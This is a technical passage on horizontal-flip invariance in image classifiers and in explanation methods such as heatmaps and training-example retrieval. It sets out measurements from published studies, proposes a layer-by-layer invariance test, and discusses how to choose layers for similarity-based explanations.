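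| Network and training | Invariance error | Share of accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, no flips | 0.410 | 5.0% |
| VGG11, flips | 0.282 | 4.0% |
| VGG11, flips and a penalty for unequal outputs | 0.063 | 0.2% |
| ResNet50, flips | 0.228 | 3.8% |
| ResNet50, flips and a penalty for unequal outputs | 0.070 | 0.5% |
| ResNet50, DINO | 0.169 | 16.6% |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v3 | 0.160 | 8.1% |

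Augmentation alone reduced the error of VGG11 by less than a third. Averaging two separately trained VGG11 networks lowered performance by 5.1%, not much more than the 4.0% for averaging a network with its own mirror copy, so the evidence for mirrored filters is modest with augmentation alone. The evidence is much stronger for the networks that were also trained with a direct penalty on differences between their outputs for x and Px.

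The self-supervised methods DINO and MoCo-v3 train a network without labels by making it give similar representations to different altered copies of a picture, including flipped ones. The two networks trained this way had a lower invariance error than the ResNet50 trained with labels and flips, but they lost more accuracy when averaged with their mirror copies. They may reach similar outputs for both orientations without mirrored filters in every layer. Alternatively, the procedure for matching channels, which Bökman and Kahl acknowledge is imperfect, may have worked less well on them.

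Image size also affected invariance. Many networks shrink their representations by applying a filter at every second position, starting from the left edge. In a row of four, the filter is applied at positions 1 and 3, but a flip moves those pixels to positions 4 and 2, which it skips. In a row of five, it is applied at positions 1, 3 and 5, and a flip only reverses their order. An image 224 pixels wide keeps an even width through the successive halvings in a ResNet50, whereas one 225 pixels wide gives odd widths. With the direct penalty, changing the width from 224 to 225 reduced the invariance error from 0.070 to 0.002, so some of the remaining difference at 224 pixels came from the sampling grid.

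### Vision transformers and self-supervised encoders

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. As *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes, the standard design then adds a learned position encoding, another list of numbers that marks where the patch was. The following layers use self-attention, which updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others.

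A vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide divides a picture 224 pixels wide into 14 columns. A flip moves a patch from the first column to the fourteenth and mirrors the pixels inside it. Nothing in the standard design ties the token for a patch to the token for its mirror image, or the position encoding for column 1 to the one for column 14. Ông and Bökman (2026) point out more generally, in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, that standard vision transformers do not explicitly encode symmetries of the image plane, so a model has to learn them from data.

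A designer can also build the symmetry into the network. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) splits a transformer's features into one half that a flip leaves unchanged and one half whose sign it reverses, like the sum and difference of the fall and rise channels. Half of the position encoding is symmetric about the middle of the picture, and the other half is antisymmetric. Such a network is equivariant, but its full representation still changes under a flip. A flip-invariant search has to use the first half of the features, or the absolute values of the second.

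*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a flip score for the final representation of a small self-supervised vision transformer, trained in the usual way on ImageNet with MoCo-v3. The score is the cosine between the representation of the flipped picture and the flipped representation of the original, and it averaged 0.870. It allows the representation to flip along with the picture, so it measures equivariance. It is also hard to judge without knowing the cosine for two unrelated pictures.

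Lee and colleagues also added a training objective that rewards equivariance at a chosen layer. Moving it from layer 3 to the last layer, layer 12, raised the flip score from 0.881 to 0.892 but lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on the representation from 69.3% to 68.2%. The accuracy with plain MoCo-v3 was 68.4%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a higher flip score at the last layer does not make that layer more useful for recognition.

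Another experiment used classifiers trained to predict, from the frozen features of a single layer, whether an image had been flipped. For the model with equivariance encouraged at layer 3, accuracy was 63% at layer 1, 79% at layer 3, 93% at layer 6, 97% at layer 9 and 76% at layer 12. For two other models, trained with different additional objectives, accuracy also peaked in the middle layers and ended at 63% and 83%. All three models had an objective that encourages a network to retain information about transformations, so a plain model may well differ. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that flip information disappears in the middle of a transformer.

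The low figure at layer 1 is only weak evidence that the layer is invariant. Early representations are close to the pixels, which a flip rearranges drastically, but a small classifier may struggle to recognize the rearrangement as a flip. Comparing h(x) with h(Px) directly is more informative than trying to predict the flip.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compare representations at each layer without specifying how a transformation should change them. Their measure, based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among the representations of a set of pictures before and after the transformation. They tested convolutional networks, transformers and simpler networks on several tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. Augmentation raised the last layer's score on most tasks, but not on adding colour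 to grey pictures. The image tests used quarter-turn rotations, so they are only indirect evidence about flips.

CKA is of limited use for choosing where to search for similar images. A flip reorders the pixels of every picture in the same way, so all distances and dot products among the flipped pictures match those among the originals. The raw pixels therefore score a perfect 1 with the common linear version of CKA, as does the pooled layer of the four-pixel network, although both would select B as the neighbour of t. CKA can reveal that a layer lacks the kind of equivariance in which a flip reorders the layer's values in the same way for every image, but explanations by training examples need a test for invariance.

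### Testing the layers of any model

The published measurements cover only a few networks, and the results depend on the training, the design and even the image width, so it is safer to measure flip invariance in the model one wants to explain. The following test needs only access to that model's layers.

1. Take a few hundred test pictures whose labels do not depend on left and right, and a pool of perhaps 10,000 training pictures. Resize and crop them first and flip afterwards, so that both versions show the same content. Turn off any random augmentation.
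2. For each layer, including the pixels as layer zero, compute h(x) and h(Px) for the test pictures and h(z) for every picture z in the pool. Where a layer has positions, test both the full list and its average over positions.
3. Subtract the layer's average representation over the pool. Calculate the average cosine between h(x) and h(Px), called c_flip, and the average cosine between unrelated pictures, called c_rand.
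4. Add Px to the pool as a planted mirror twin, leaving out x and any near-duplicates of it. Rank the pool by similarity to x with the measure that the explanation will use, and record the rank of the twin. Remove the twin before testing the next picture.
5. Repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

A simple way to include the baseline is

score = (c_flip − c_rand) / (1 − c_rand).

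The score is 1 if the representations of x and Px always point in the same direction, and 0 if the mirror image is no closer to the original than an unrelated picture is. A c_flip of 0.87 gives a score of 0.86 when unrelated pictures have an average cosine of 0.1, but only 0.35 when that average is 0.8. Subtracting the average representation in step 3 usually lowers this baseline, much as subtracting the mean brightness did for pixels. This subtraction also matters for very small layers. The summed layer of the four-pixel network is a single positive number, so before centring its cosine is 1 for any two of the pictures.

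The twin's rank reflects what a user will see more closely than its cosine with x does. If x and Px have a cosine of 0.95 but 20 other training pictures have a cosine of 0.97 with x, the explanation will show those 20 first. In the four-pixel example, the twin A ranks second by squared distance in the pixels, the filter channels and the pooled layer, and first only in the summed layer. For a real model, the median rank and the share of twins in first place are both worth reporting. If a layer's features did not reflect the relation between x and its twin, the twin would rank around the middle of the pool on average.

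Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy helps separate learned invariance from invariance due to the network's design. *REViT-v2* (2026) uses randomly initialized weights for this purpose when it measures the equivariance of a transformer designed to be equivariant to rotations and reflections. Averaging over positions can make even random features respond less to a flip, so a good score is evidence of learned invariance only if it exceeds the untrained copy's score.

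### Invariance by collapse

A layer that maps every picture to the same point is perfectly invariant but useless for finding similar pictures. Bökman and Kahl note that a network that always outputs zero satisfies the definition of invariance. Such a network would also satisfy a training objective that rewards only agreement between its outputs for x and Px. Lee and colleagues guard against a similar failure with an objective that also pushes the representations of different pictures apart.

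Near-collapse can also make a measurement misleading. Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks on sets of points in the plane, using a common measure of how much small rotations change a network's output relative to the output's size. An untrained network scored best, and a network that was exactly equivariant by construction scored worst. The untrained network's outputs were nearly constant, so rotating the input barely changed them. CKA correctly ranked the equivariant network above the untrained one. In a flip test, a baseline of unrelated pictures can reveal collapse, because a collapsed layer gives them a high cosine too.

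Counting every tie against the planted twin prevents a constant layer from getting a perfect result by chance. On such a layer, every picture in the pool is at distance zero from x, so a program could happen to list the twin first. With ties counted against it, the twin ranks 10,001st on a constant layer if the pool contains 10,000 other pictures. On a layer that records only the class, a horse's twin ties with every other horse, so it ranks 1,001st if the pool contains 1,000 other horses.

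The twin can also rank first for the wrong reason. A layer that recorded only a picture's overall colours, as the ColourHash fingerprint does, would place nearly every twin first, but the next neighbour of a brown horse might be a brown sofa. This can be tested by removing the twin and checking how often the nearest remaining pictures have the same class as x. Accuracy on this check varies with the layer and is a separate factor in choosing a layer for explanations by training examples.

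Retrieval within a class needs its own check, because a layer can group all horses together and still lose the differences between them. One way is to search a pool of only horses for an added copy of x, flipped and slightly cropped so that the match isn't exact. If the data include finer labels, such as breed or pose (but not the direction a horse faces), the nearest neighbours should share those labels too.

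## Testing whether an explanation survives a flip

Even if a layer represents an image and its mirror image similarly, their explanations may differ, because an explanation can also depend on gradients, a reference image or a separately fitted concept classifier. The direct test is to check that the model gives both images the same output, then run the explanation method on each and compare the results.

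### Checking the model first

The check should cover all the class probabilities for x and Px, because they can change while the top label stays the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the cosine between the two lists of probabilities, which equals 1 only if the lists are identical, because each list sums to 1. However, the cosine can stay close to 1 even when the probabilities change noticeably. If a two-class model gives "horse" a probability of 0.97 for a photograph and 0.90 for its mirror image, the cosine is 0.997, although the probability of the other class has more than tripled. The largest change in any class's probability is easier to interpret.

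A model can fail this check even after training with flips. *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks* (2021) reports on a convolutional network trained with random flips on 165 photographs of 15 people. Its "flip violation", a measure of how often the network treats a picture and its mirror image differently, was 14.17% on the training pictures and 31.11% on the validation pictures. A network with the symmetry built in scored exactly zero. The dataset is tiny, so large models may do much better.

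If a model's outputs for an image and its flip differ, a changed explanation may be correct. For example, the four-pixel model with weights [1, 0, 0, −1] gives t and its mirror image A opposite labels. An explanation that stayed the same would not show this sensitivity to left and right.

### Pictures whose meaning changes

Sometimes the model should give a different output for the flipped image. A flip makes text unreadable and can turn one letter into another. Mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the other side of the body, which a doctor would read as a rare anatomical condition or a mislabelled image.

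Flipping a driving image turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one. A model that outputs a steering angle, with zero meaning straight ahead, should therefore satisfy f(Px) = −f(x). The chain rule then gives ∇f(Px) = −P∇f(x), so a correct gradient heatmap flips with the image and changes sign. The ordinary equivariance test would give this heatmap a cosine of −1, the worst possible result.

Less obvious cases are common in photographs of people. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network on Instagram photographs to tell originals from mirrored copies. It was right 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and a version trained on photographs without text reached 74%. The clues included shirt collars, which have buttons on a particular side, and the way people hold guitars. On a second collection of photographs, accuracy was only 55% to 59%, so how much these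 clues help depends heavily on the pictures.

An earlier version of the network reached 92% on the Instagram photographs, partly by detecting traces of image processing near the corners. Lin and colleagues show that JPEG compression and in-camera processing can leave traces that differ between a picture and its mirror image. A model's output could therefore change after a flip even when a person sees nothing in the picture that depends on left and right.

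Training on flipped copies of images with the same labels can reduce accuracy where orientation matters. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes flips as safe for ordinary object recognition but potentially unsafe for digits and text. On handwritten digits, *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) reports that horizontal flips lowered average accuracy over nine training runs from 98.08% to 97.37%, which means about 37% more errors.

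*CURE-TSR* (2017) reports a larger loss on traffic signs, where adding flipped pictures cut average accuracy by more than 6.5%. The "no stopping" sign has two crossed diagonal lines and the "no parking" sign has one. With flips, a simple classifier's learned template for "no parking" gained a second diagonal, much as the horse template in CS231n gained a second head. The model then confused the two signs more often.

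Flips don't always do harm. In *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (2020), a supervised network scored 93 on GTSRB, a different set of traffic signs, both with and without flips. The average could stay the same even if results worsened for a few classes, so it is worth checking each class separately.

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, examined how increasingly heavy cropping of training pictures affects individual classes. They trained networks with and without random flips on three datasets, averaging four runs per setting. Flips slightly raised average accuracy on all three, but the losses from cropping generally began at lighter cropping. For sandals, for example, the best amount of cropping fell from 40% to 36%. Angelakis and Rass describe the effect as "not gravely consequential", and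 most of the harm to particular classes in their experiments came from the cropping.

*Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) proposes letting a model learn a different amount of augmentation for each class. Its main example is rotation, which is harmless for most digits but can make a 6 look like a 9. Similarly, a flip test can include only the classes for which left and right are irrelevant.

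### Scoring the explanation

Crabbé and van der Schaar define two scores for a group G of transformations. A group is a set that includes leaving the picture unchanged, and in which every transformation can be undone and any two can be combined without leaving the set. The scores are

Inv(e, x) = average over g in G of sim(e(gx), e(x)),

Equiv(e, x) = average over g in G of sim(e(gx), g e(x)).

Here sim is the cosine similarity if the explanation is a list of numbers, and the share of matching entries if it is a list of yes-or-no answers. The invariance score applies to explanations based on training examples or concepts, and the equivariance score applies to heatmaps.

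For a mirror flip, G contains only the identity I and the flip P, so the scores become

Inv(e, x) = [1 + sim(e(Px), e(x))]/2,

Equiv(e, x) = [1 + sim(e(Px), Pe(x))]/2.

The 1 comes from comparing the explanation of the unchanged picture with itself. It raises every imperfect score, so two explanations with a cosine similarity of 0 get a score of 0.5. For a single flip, it's clearer to report the similarity without this term.

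An explanation by training examples can list an image's pixel cosines with A and B. The list is (0.259, 0.966) for t and (1, 0.378) for the mirror image Pt. The cosine between these lists is 0.584, which gives an invariance score of 0.792. This score is fairly high even though the top choice has switched from B to A, an image from another class. Subtracting each list's average before taking the cosine gives −1, because the two entries have changed order. With thousands of training images, two lists of positive scores can have a cosine close to 1 even if their top few images differ, so the test should also record how often the top image stays the same.

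To test a heatmap method, we flip the heatmap for an image t and compare it with the heatmap for the flipped image Pt. For example, the linear model with weights [1, −1, −1, 1] gives both t and Pt a score of 4. One method produces a heatmap for this model by multiplying each weight by the difference between the pixel and the matching pixel of a reference image.

| Reference image | Heatmap for t, flipped | Heatmap for Pt | Cosine | Equivariance score |
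|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | [1, −1, −5, 9] | [1, −1, −5, 9] | 1 | 1 |
| [4, 0, 0, 0] | [1, −1, −5, 5] | [−3, −1, −5, 9] | 0.876 | 0.938 |

The model is exactly invariant in both rows, so the mismatch in the second row comes entirely from the lopsided reference image. Forgetting to flip the first heatmap before comparing the two is an easy mistake. With the black reference image, it would lower the cosine from 1 to 0.259 and make a perfectly equivariant heatmap appear to fail the test.

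Some methods use random numbers and give slightly different explanations each time. Running such a method twice on the unchanged picture shows how much variation to expect without a flip. Comparing explanations of unrelated pictures shows how much similarity to expect even when the pictures have little in common. If a heatmap method always marks the centre, for example, its explanations will have high cosine similarity even for unrelated pictures.

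Comparing complete heatmaps is also safer than comparing short lists of the most important pixels. If a picture is exactly symmetrical, Px = x, and equivariance requires e(x) = Pe(x). Opposite pixels must therefore have equal scores, so a method that names only one top pixel has to break the tie arbitrarily. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) makes this argument for networks that process graphs, where symmetrical parts are often interchangeable. Exact ties are rarer in photographs, but in a nearly symmetrical picture of a face, a tiny difference could decide which eye ranks first.

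### The published experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar applied their scores to seven datasets, only two of which involved reflections.

| Data | Transformations | Model | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Shifts in time | Convolutional network | 1,000 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | Reordering the atoms | Graph network | 433 |
| ModelNet40 (3D point clouds) | Reordering the points | Deep Set | 1,000 |
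| IMDb (film reviews) | Reordering the words | Bag-of-words network | 500 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Horizontal and vertical shifts | Convolutional network | 500 |
| CIFAR100 (objects) | Rotations and reflections | WideResNet | 500 |
| STL10 (objects) | Rotations and reflections | WideResNet | 500 |

The first five models are exactly invariant by design. For example, the bag-of-words network counts words without recording their order. The molecules and point clouds have too many possible orderings to test them all, so Crabbé and van der Schaar sampled 50 for each example. The FashionMNIST pictures have a black border, so the clothing can shift without being cut off.

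The WideResNet used for CIFAR100 and STL10 has a design that strongly favours invariance to reflections and to rotations in steps of 45°, but training can break this invariance, so the models are only approximately invariant. Because 45° rotations create artefacts in the pictures, the tests used quarter turns with and without a reflection. These eight transformations form a dihedral group. The left-right flip is one of them, but it was not scored separately.

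On the exactly invariant models, heatmap methods with an all-zero reference input behaved as the theory predicts, but Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, which use random reference inputs, did not. In five Gradient SHAP failures on FashionMNIST, chosen as illustrations, the cosine similarity between the aligned heatmaps was only 0.06 to 0.21.

Methods that select training examples using the model's loss were consistently invariant on these models. Methods based on representations, including the concept classifiers, were invariant only when they used an invariant layer. In the FashionMNIST network, only an average over positions and one more layer of weights separate the "equivariant" layer from the "invariant" one. Averaging removes the effect of shifts, so this comparison supports pooling as the cause of invariance much more strongly than it supports depth.

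The most detailed figures come from an additional test of the STL10 networks on CINIC-10, another image dataset with matching classes. For the last column below, I removed the unchanged picture's contribution to the score by calculating (8 × score − 1)/7.

| Method | Type of explanation | Published score | Score without the unchanged picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Heatmap | 0.87 | 0.85 |
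| DeepLift | Heatmap | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gradient SHAP | Heatmap | 0.81 | about 0.78 |
| TracIn | Training examples, from the loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Influence functions | Training examples, from the loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SimplEx, equivariant layer | Training examples, from a representation | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| SimplEx, invariant layer | Training examples, from a representation | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Representation similarity, equivariant layer | Training examples, from a representation | 0.64 | 0.59 |
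| Representation similarity, invariant layer | Training examples, from a representation | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The adjusted value for Gradient SHAP is approximate because its random numbers can change the result even when the picture stays the same. The loss-based scores are impressive, but Crabbé and van der Schaar differentiated the loss with respect to only the last layer's parameters and used 100 training examples. These scores don't show whether gradients over the whole network would be equally stable.

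Representation similarity, which takes the dot product between representations, scored 0.64 on the equivariant layer and 0.98 on the invariant layer. Part of this difference may come from the use of cosines, because lists of positive scores tend to have high cosines. The WideResNet's "invariant" layer ends with a ReLU, so its values and the dot products between them are never negative. The "equivariant" layer is the network's first convolution, which has no ReLU, so its dot products can be negative.

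SimplEx, which approximates a picture's representation as a weighted mixture of training examples, improved much less. The layer labelled "invariant" comes just before the network averages over positions, so its values could still move with the picture. Small changes in a representation might also lead SimplEx to a different mixture that fits about equally well. The published results do not distinguish between these possible causes.

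### Five guidelines and their limits

Crabbé and van der Schaar draw five practical guidelines from their proofs and experiments:

1. For heatmaps, use a reference input that the transformations leave unchanged.
2. For explanations by training examples, use a loss-based method or take the representations from an invariant layer.
3. Fit concept classifiers to an invariant layer.
4. If a method still isn't invariant, average its explanations over the transformations, provided that the model itself is invariant.
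5. Do not assume that a nearly invariant model has nearly invariant explanations.

The advice about layers matters most for methods that use representations. The small network with fall and rise channels showed that an invariant output doesn't guarantee the network has an invariant layer, so finding one requires measurement.

The last guideline matters for most models trained with flips. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested it by replacing the average over positions in their heartbeat and clothing networks with a layer that keeps every position separate. They trained one version with random shifts and another without. The version trained with shifts was almost invariant, but its heatmaps were noticeably less equivariant. The same weakness can affect methods that select training examples by their gradients.

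Measuring how sensitive an explanation is to small changes in the input cannot replace this test. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared a standard measure of this sensitivity with equivariance on the heartbeat network trained with shifts. More sensitive explanations tended to be less equivariant, but the correlations ranged only from −0.23 for feature ablation to −0.62 for Integrated Gradients.

### Averaging over both orientations

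For a mirror flip, the averaging method replaces an explanation e(x) with

e_avg(x) = [e(x) + e(Px)]/2.

Flipping x only swaps the two terms, so e_avg(Px) = e_avg(x). This holds for any explanation method and any model, and averaging takes two runs instead of one. For larger groups, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that invariance increased as they averaged over more transformations and became perfect when they included all of them.

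In the four-pixel example, averaging the pixel cosines over both orientations still ranks B (0.672) above A (0.630). The explanation now has an invariance score of 1, but it selects the wrong image for the model with weights [1, −1, −1, 1], which treats t and A alike. Before averaging, the method at least selected A for the flipped picture, whereas now it selects B for both orientations. Using the higher of the two cosines instead of their average would select A, so two invariant versions of the same pixel comparison can disagree.

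Heatmaps need a different average. Adding the heatmaps for a horse and its mirror image directly would mark the head on both sides of the picture. Flipping the second heatmap back first gives

e_avg(x) = [e(x) + Pe(Px)]/2,

which is equivariant. With the lopsided reference image [4, 0, 0, 0], this average gives t the heatmap [7, −5, −1, −1]. The symmetrical reference image [2, 0, 0, 2] would give the same result directly. Averaging has therefore removed the asymmetry, but it has not shown that this is the right reference image for the question.

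Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend methods that are invariant by design rather than methods that average explanations across transformed versions of a picture. They interpret an averaged explanation as applying to all those versions, including the original. For a concept, the average is the fraction of versions in which the classifier detects it. If a classifier detects a saddle in a horse photograph or its mirror image, but not both, the average is 0.5 for each image. This is consistent but doesn't show whether the representation contains a saddle.

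Averaging can also hide a real difference. If a model gives t and A opposite labels, an averaged explanation by training examples will still be the same for both, so the model check has to come first.

### Consistent explanations and the model's evidence

Jiao and colleagues use a training method that changes the model itself instead of adjusting its explanations afterward. They compared it with two existing methods that train for consistent gradient heatmaps. They measured the overlap between the highlighted regions before and after a left-right flip, with a penalty for very large regions.

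| Model | Before training for consistency | GC | CGC | Jiao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The two existing methods, GC and CGC, train for agreement between gradient heatmaps, which did not improve this score. The regions in the test came from a search that more directly measures how parts of the picture affect the model's output. The new method uses the same kind of search during training, which gives it an advantage here. In a related experiment, it also reduced the highlighted area for ViT-B/16 from 55% to 31% of the picture, so some of its higher score may reflect a smaller penalty rather than better agreement.

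Researchers disagree more broadly about how much symmetry can establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to define interpretability through the transformations that should preserve an explanation's meaning. It objects that the proposal leaves unclear which practical failures follow from breaking a symmetry, and warns that focusing on symmetries people understand could lead researchers to overlook parts of a model that don't follow them. The source tag in the horse photographs illustrates the risk, because a test that scored explanations only on agreement between orientations could favour one that omitted the tag over one that revealed the model's dependence on it.

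## Choosing the layer for explanations by training examples

A search for similar training pictures can return the same results when the image is flipped and still be a poor explanation. For a photograph of a grey horse grazing, a user would expect other horses, ideally grey or grazing ones. The last hidden layer often changes least when the image is flipped, but it also tends to lose the detail that separates one kind of horse from another. The alternatives are the raw pixels, a middle layer, all hidden layers joined into one list, and the gradients of the loss.

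### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues compared most of these options using three tests, which they regard as minimum requirements for a similarity measure. A measure that passes all three may still give poor explanations.

The model randomization test ranks the training examples by their similarity to a test case twice, once with the trained model and once with a copy that has random weights. If the explanation depends on the model, the correlation between the two rankings should be close to zero. Pixel similarity does not use the weights, so its rank correlation is exactly 1 on any dataset and it fails the test.

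The identical class test requires the most similar training example to belong to the class that the model predicts for the test case. A user who is shown a dog as the reason for the label "cat" will probably stop trusting the model, even if the label is right.

The identical subclass test checks for finer detail. Hanawa and colleagues randomly grouped the original classes into two new ones and trained the model only to tell these two apart. Cats, trucks and frogs might all become class A, for example. For a picture of a cat, a measure passes if the training example it ranks as most similar is also a cat, even though the model never received that label. Because the grouping is random, a measure can't do well just by reflecting a natural category such as animals.

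The experiments covered two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements, with 13 combinations of dataset and model. Hanawa and colleagues repeated each test ten times, each time training on a random subset of the data and sampling 500 test cases. The table gives the average success rates for comparisons that use the cosine.

| Compared by cosine | Same class, published | Same class, seven networks | Same subclass, published | Same subclass, seven networks |
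|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.614 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.636 | 0.634 |
| All hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.738 | 0.737 |
| Gradients | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.753 | 0.719 |

The published averages are not quite comparable across rows. Six of the 13 models are logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers, so the rows for hidden layers cover only the seven neural networks. The columns for seven networks average the individual results for those same models in every row. The two published figures for raw inputs appear to be swapped, since the individual results average 0.634 for class and 0.666 for subclass.

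On the seven networks, the last hidden layer is much better than the raw inputs at finding the class but no better at finding the subclass. Gradient cosine is best at finding the class, while all hidden layers together are slightly better at finding the subclass.

These averages still mix images with text and tables. The results for the three image networks are more relevant here:

| Compared by cosine | MNIST, small network: class | subclass | CIFAR-10, small network: class | subclass | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2: class | subclass |
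|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| All hidden layers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Gradients | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

MNIST suits pixel similarity unusually well because its handwritten digits are centred and all face the right way. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are a better guide to the horse problem. On these, similarity in MobileNetV2's last layer picks an example from the right class every time, but from the right subclass only 32% of the time. If each new class contained five of the original ones, a random picture from the correct class would be from the right subclass 20% of the time. A network that only has to separate class A from class B has little need to keep cats apart from trucks in its last layer when both belong to A.

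Users often see several examples, so Hanawa and colleagues also required all of the ten most similar pictures to match. With MobileNetV2, the last layer met this condition for class in 98% of cases and for subclass in almost none. The rates were 84% for class and 16% for subclass with all hidden layers together, and 92% and 6% with gradient cosine. Even when the most similar picture is a good match, the rest of the list may therefore be less specific.

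### Problems with joining all the layers

Hanawa and colleagues count joining all the layers as failing the model randomization test, although it looks like a good compromise. The correlation between rankings from the trained and random networks was 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on one of the tables. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.09 for the small network and 0.02 for MobileNetV2, so the failure depends on the data.

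A likely cause is that early layers produce far more values than late ones. In the MNIST network, the first layer has 16 channels and produces up to 12,544 values for a 28×28-pixel image, while the last hidden layer produces only 16. If the joined list keeps every position, most of its values come from the early layers, where even random filters preserve much of the similarity between pixels.

The same imbalance makes the joined list sensitive to flips. In the four-pixel network with fall and rise channels, only the final sum is invariant. Joining the filter outputs, the pooled values and the sum gives a squared distance of 64 + 32 + 0 = 96 between t and its mirror twin A, but only 12 + 4 + 4 = 20 between t and B, which belongs to another class. The invariant layer has almost no effect on the ranking. Averaging each layer over positions and scaling it to the same length before joining would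 reduce the imbalance. Leaving out layers that change under a flip would address the sensitivity directly.

### One layer at a time

Unlike Hanawa and colleagues, Dong and colleagues tested individual middle layers. They trained a ResNet18 with 20 convolutional layers separately on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each layer, they found the training pictures with the highest cosine similarity to a test picture and let these neighbours vote on its class. They then compared the vote's accuracy with the network's.

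On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the middle layers gave the highest accuracy, and the vote sometimes did better than the network. On CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 roughly matched the network, but accuracy fell sharply at layer 15. The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did.

The neighbours of one CIFAR-10 car changed with layer depth. In the first layers, they were pictures with a similar blue and white colour scheme. At layers 7, 9 and 14, they were cars with similar bonnets, headlights and visible tyres. At layer 15, they came from several other classes. By layers 18 to 20, some of the neighbours had wheels and the general form of a vehicle but otherwise looked little like the test picture.

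The drop at layer 15 may have more to do with the design of ResNet18 than with depth. The network consists of blocks that each compute a correction and add it to the block's input. In the numbering used by Dong and colleagues, layer 15 appears to be the last convolution of a block, so its output is the correction before the input is added. Layers 16 and 19 appear to be the first convolutions of later blocks, which receive the completed sum. Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, representations should be taken after the addition.

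They did not test flips either, and their results on digits and clothing are weak evidence about horses, which can face left or right in pictures. When the training pictures all have a similar position and orientation, a layer can preserve the difference between left and right without making the vote less accurate.

Accuracy is also different from agreement with the network. If the neighbours' vote is more accurate than the network, the two must disagree on some pictures. For those pictures, the neighbours support a label that the network did not give, so they cannot explain its prediction.

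### Class-level explanations from the last layer

Explanations from the last layer often repeat the same few training pictures. *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024) measures this with a score called coverage, which is the number of different training pictures shown across a test set divided by the total number of examples shown. If 100 test pictures each come with three examples, 300 examples are shown, and a coverage of 10% means that only 30 different pictures appear among them.

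They tested influence functions and two related methods, TracIn and representer points, all restricted to the last layer of a ResNet-18. Coverage was between 10% and 50%. Test images with the same predicted class often received largely the same examples, which suggests these methods showed typical or prominent members of a class instead of explaining individual predictions.

Sarvmaili and colleagues also tested whether each method could find a known match. They altered a training picture slightly, used it as the test picture and checked whether the method returned the original. When the alteration was a little added noise, the three last-layer methods succeeded at most 10% of the time. A new method, HD-Explain, succeeded more than 80% of the time, as did a version of it that uses the last hidden layer instead of the pixels. The last layer must therefore have contained enough information to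 identify a near-copy.

This suggests that the scoring is one cause of the repetition. When a loss-based method uses only the last layer, its basic score multiplies two similarities, one between the model's errors on the training and test pictures and one between their last-layer representations. The errors on test pictures labelled "horse" point in similar directions. Training pictures of horses that the model fits badly have large errors, so they can get high scores for nearly all of these test pictures. Using a cosine removes this advantage because it ignores the size of the errors.

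But finding a near-copy is easier than finding other pictures of the same kind, so HD-Explain's success doesn't contradict the weak subclass results of Hanawa and colleagues. A layer may place a grey horse very close to its noisy copy and still mix the other grey horses with brown ones.

When Sarvmaili and colleagues used a horizontal flip instead of noise, the pixel version of HD-Explain became less successful, while the last-layer version declined less. This is consistent with how the pixel version works, since it combines the similarity of the pixels with that of the gradients with respect to the pixels, and a flip moves both. Comparing the two versions is more informative than looking at the small effect on the other last-layer methods, which had little success to begin with. The networks' training also included flipped pictures.

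The last layer does well on agreement with the model. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen used the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over positions, to find the 20 nearest training pictures. A vote among these 20 was right on 74.77% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 76.13% for the network. On pictures containing a small patch designed to fool the network, the vote was right on 59.30% and the network on 55.04%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 4.26% of those pictures.

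Averaging over positions can make pictures match because of their backgrounds. In one example, the vote labelled an ibex "parachute" because many parachute pictures also show clouds in a blue sky. Nguyen and colleagues therefore re-ranked the 50 nearest pictures by their five best-matching pairs of patches. On a set of bird photographs, this raised accuracy from 54.72% to 60.29% with features from a network trained on ImageNet, but lowered it from 85.46% to 84.98% with features from a network trained on a large nature collection.

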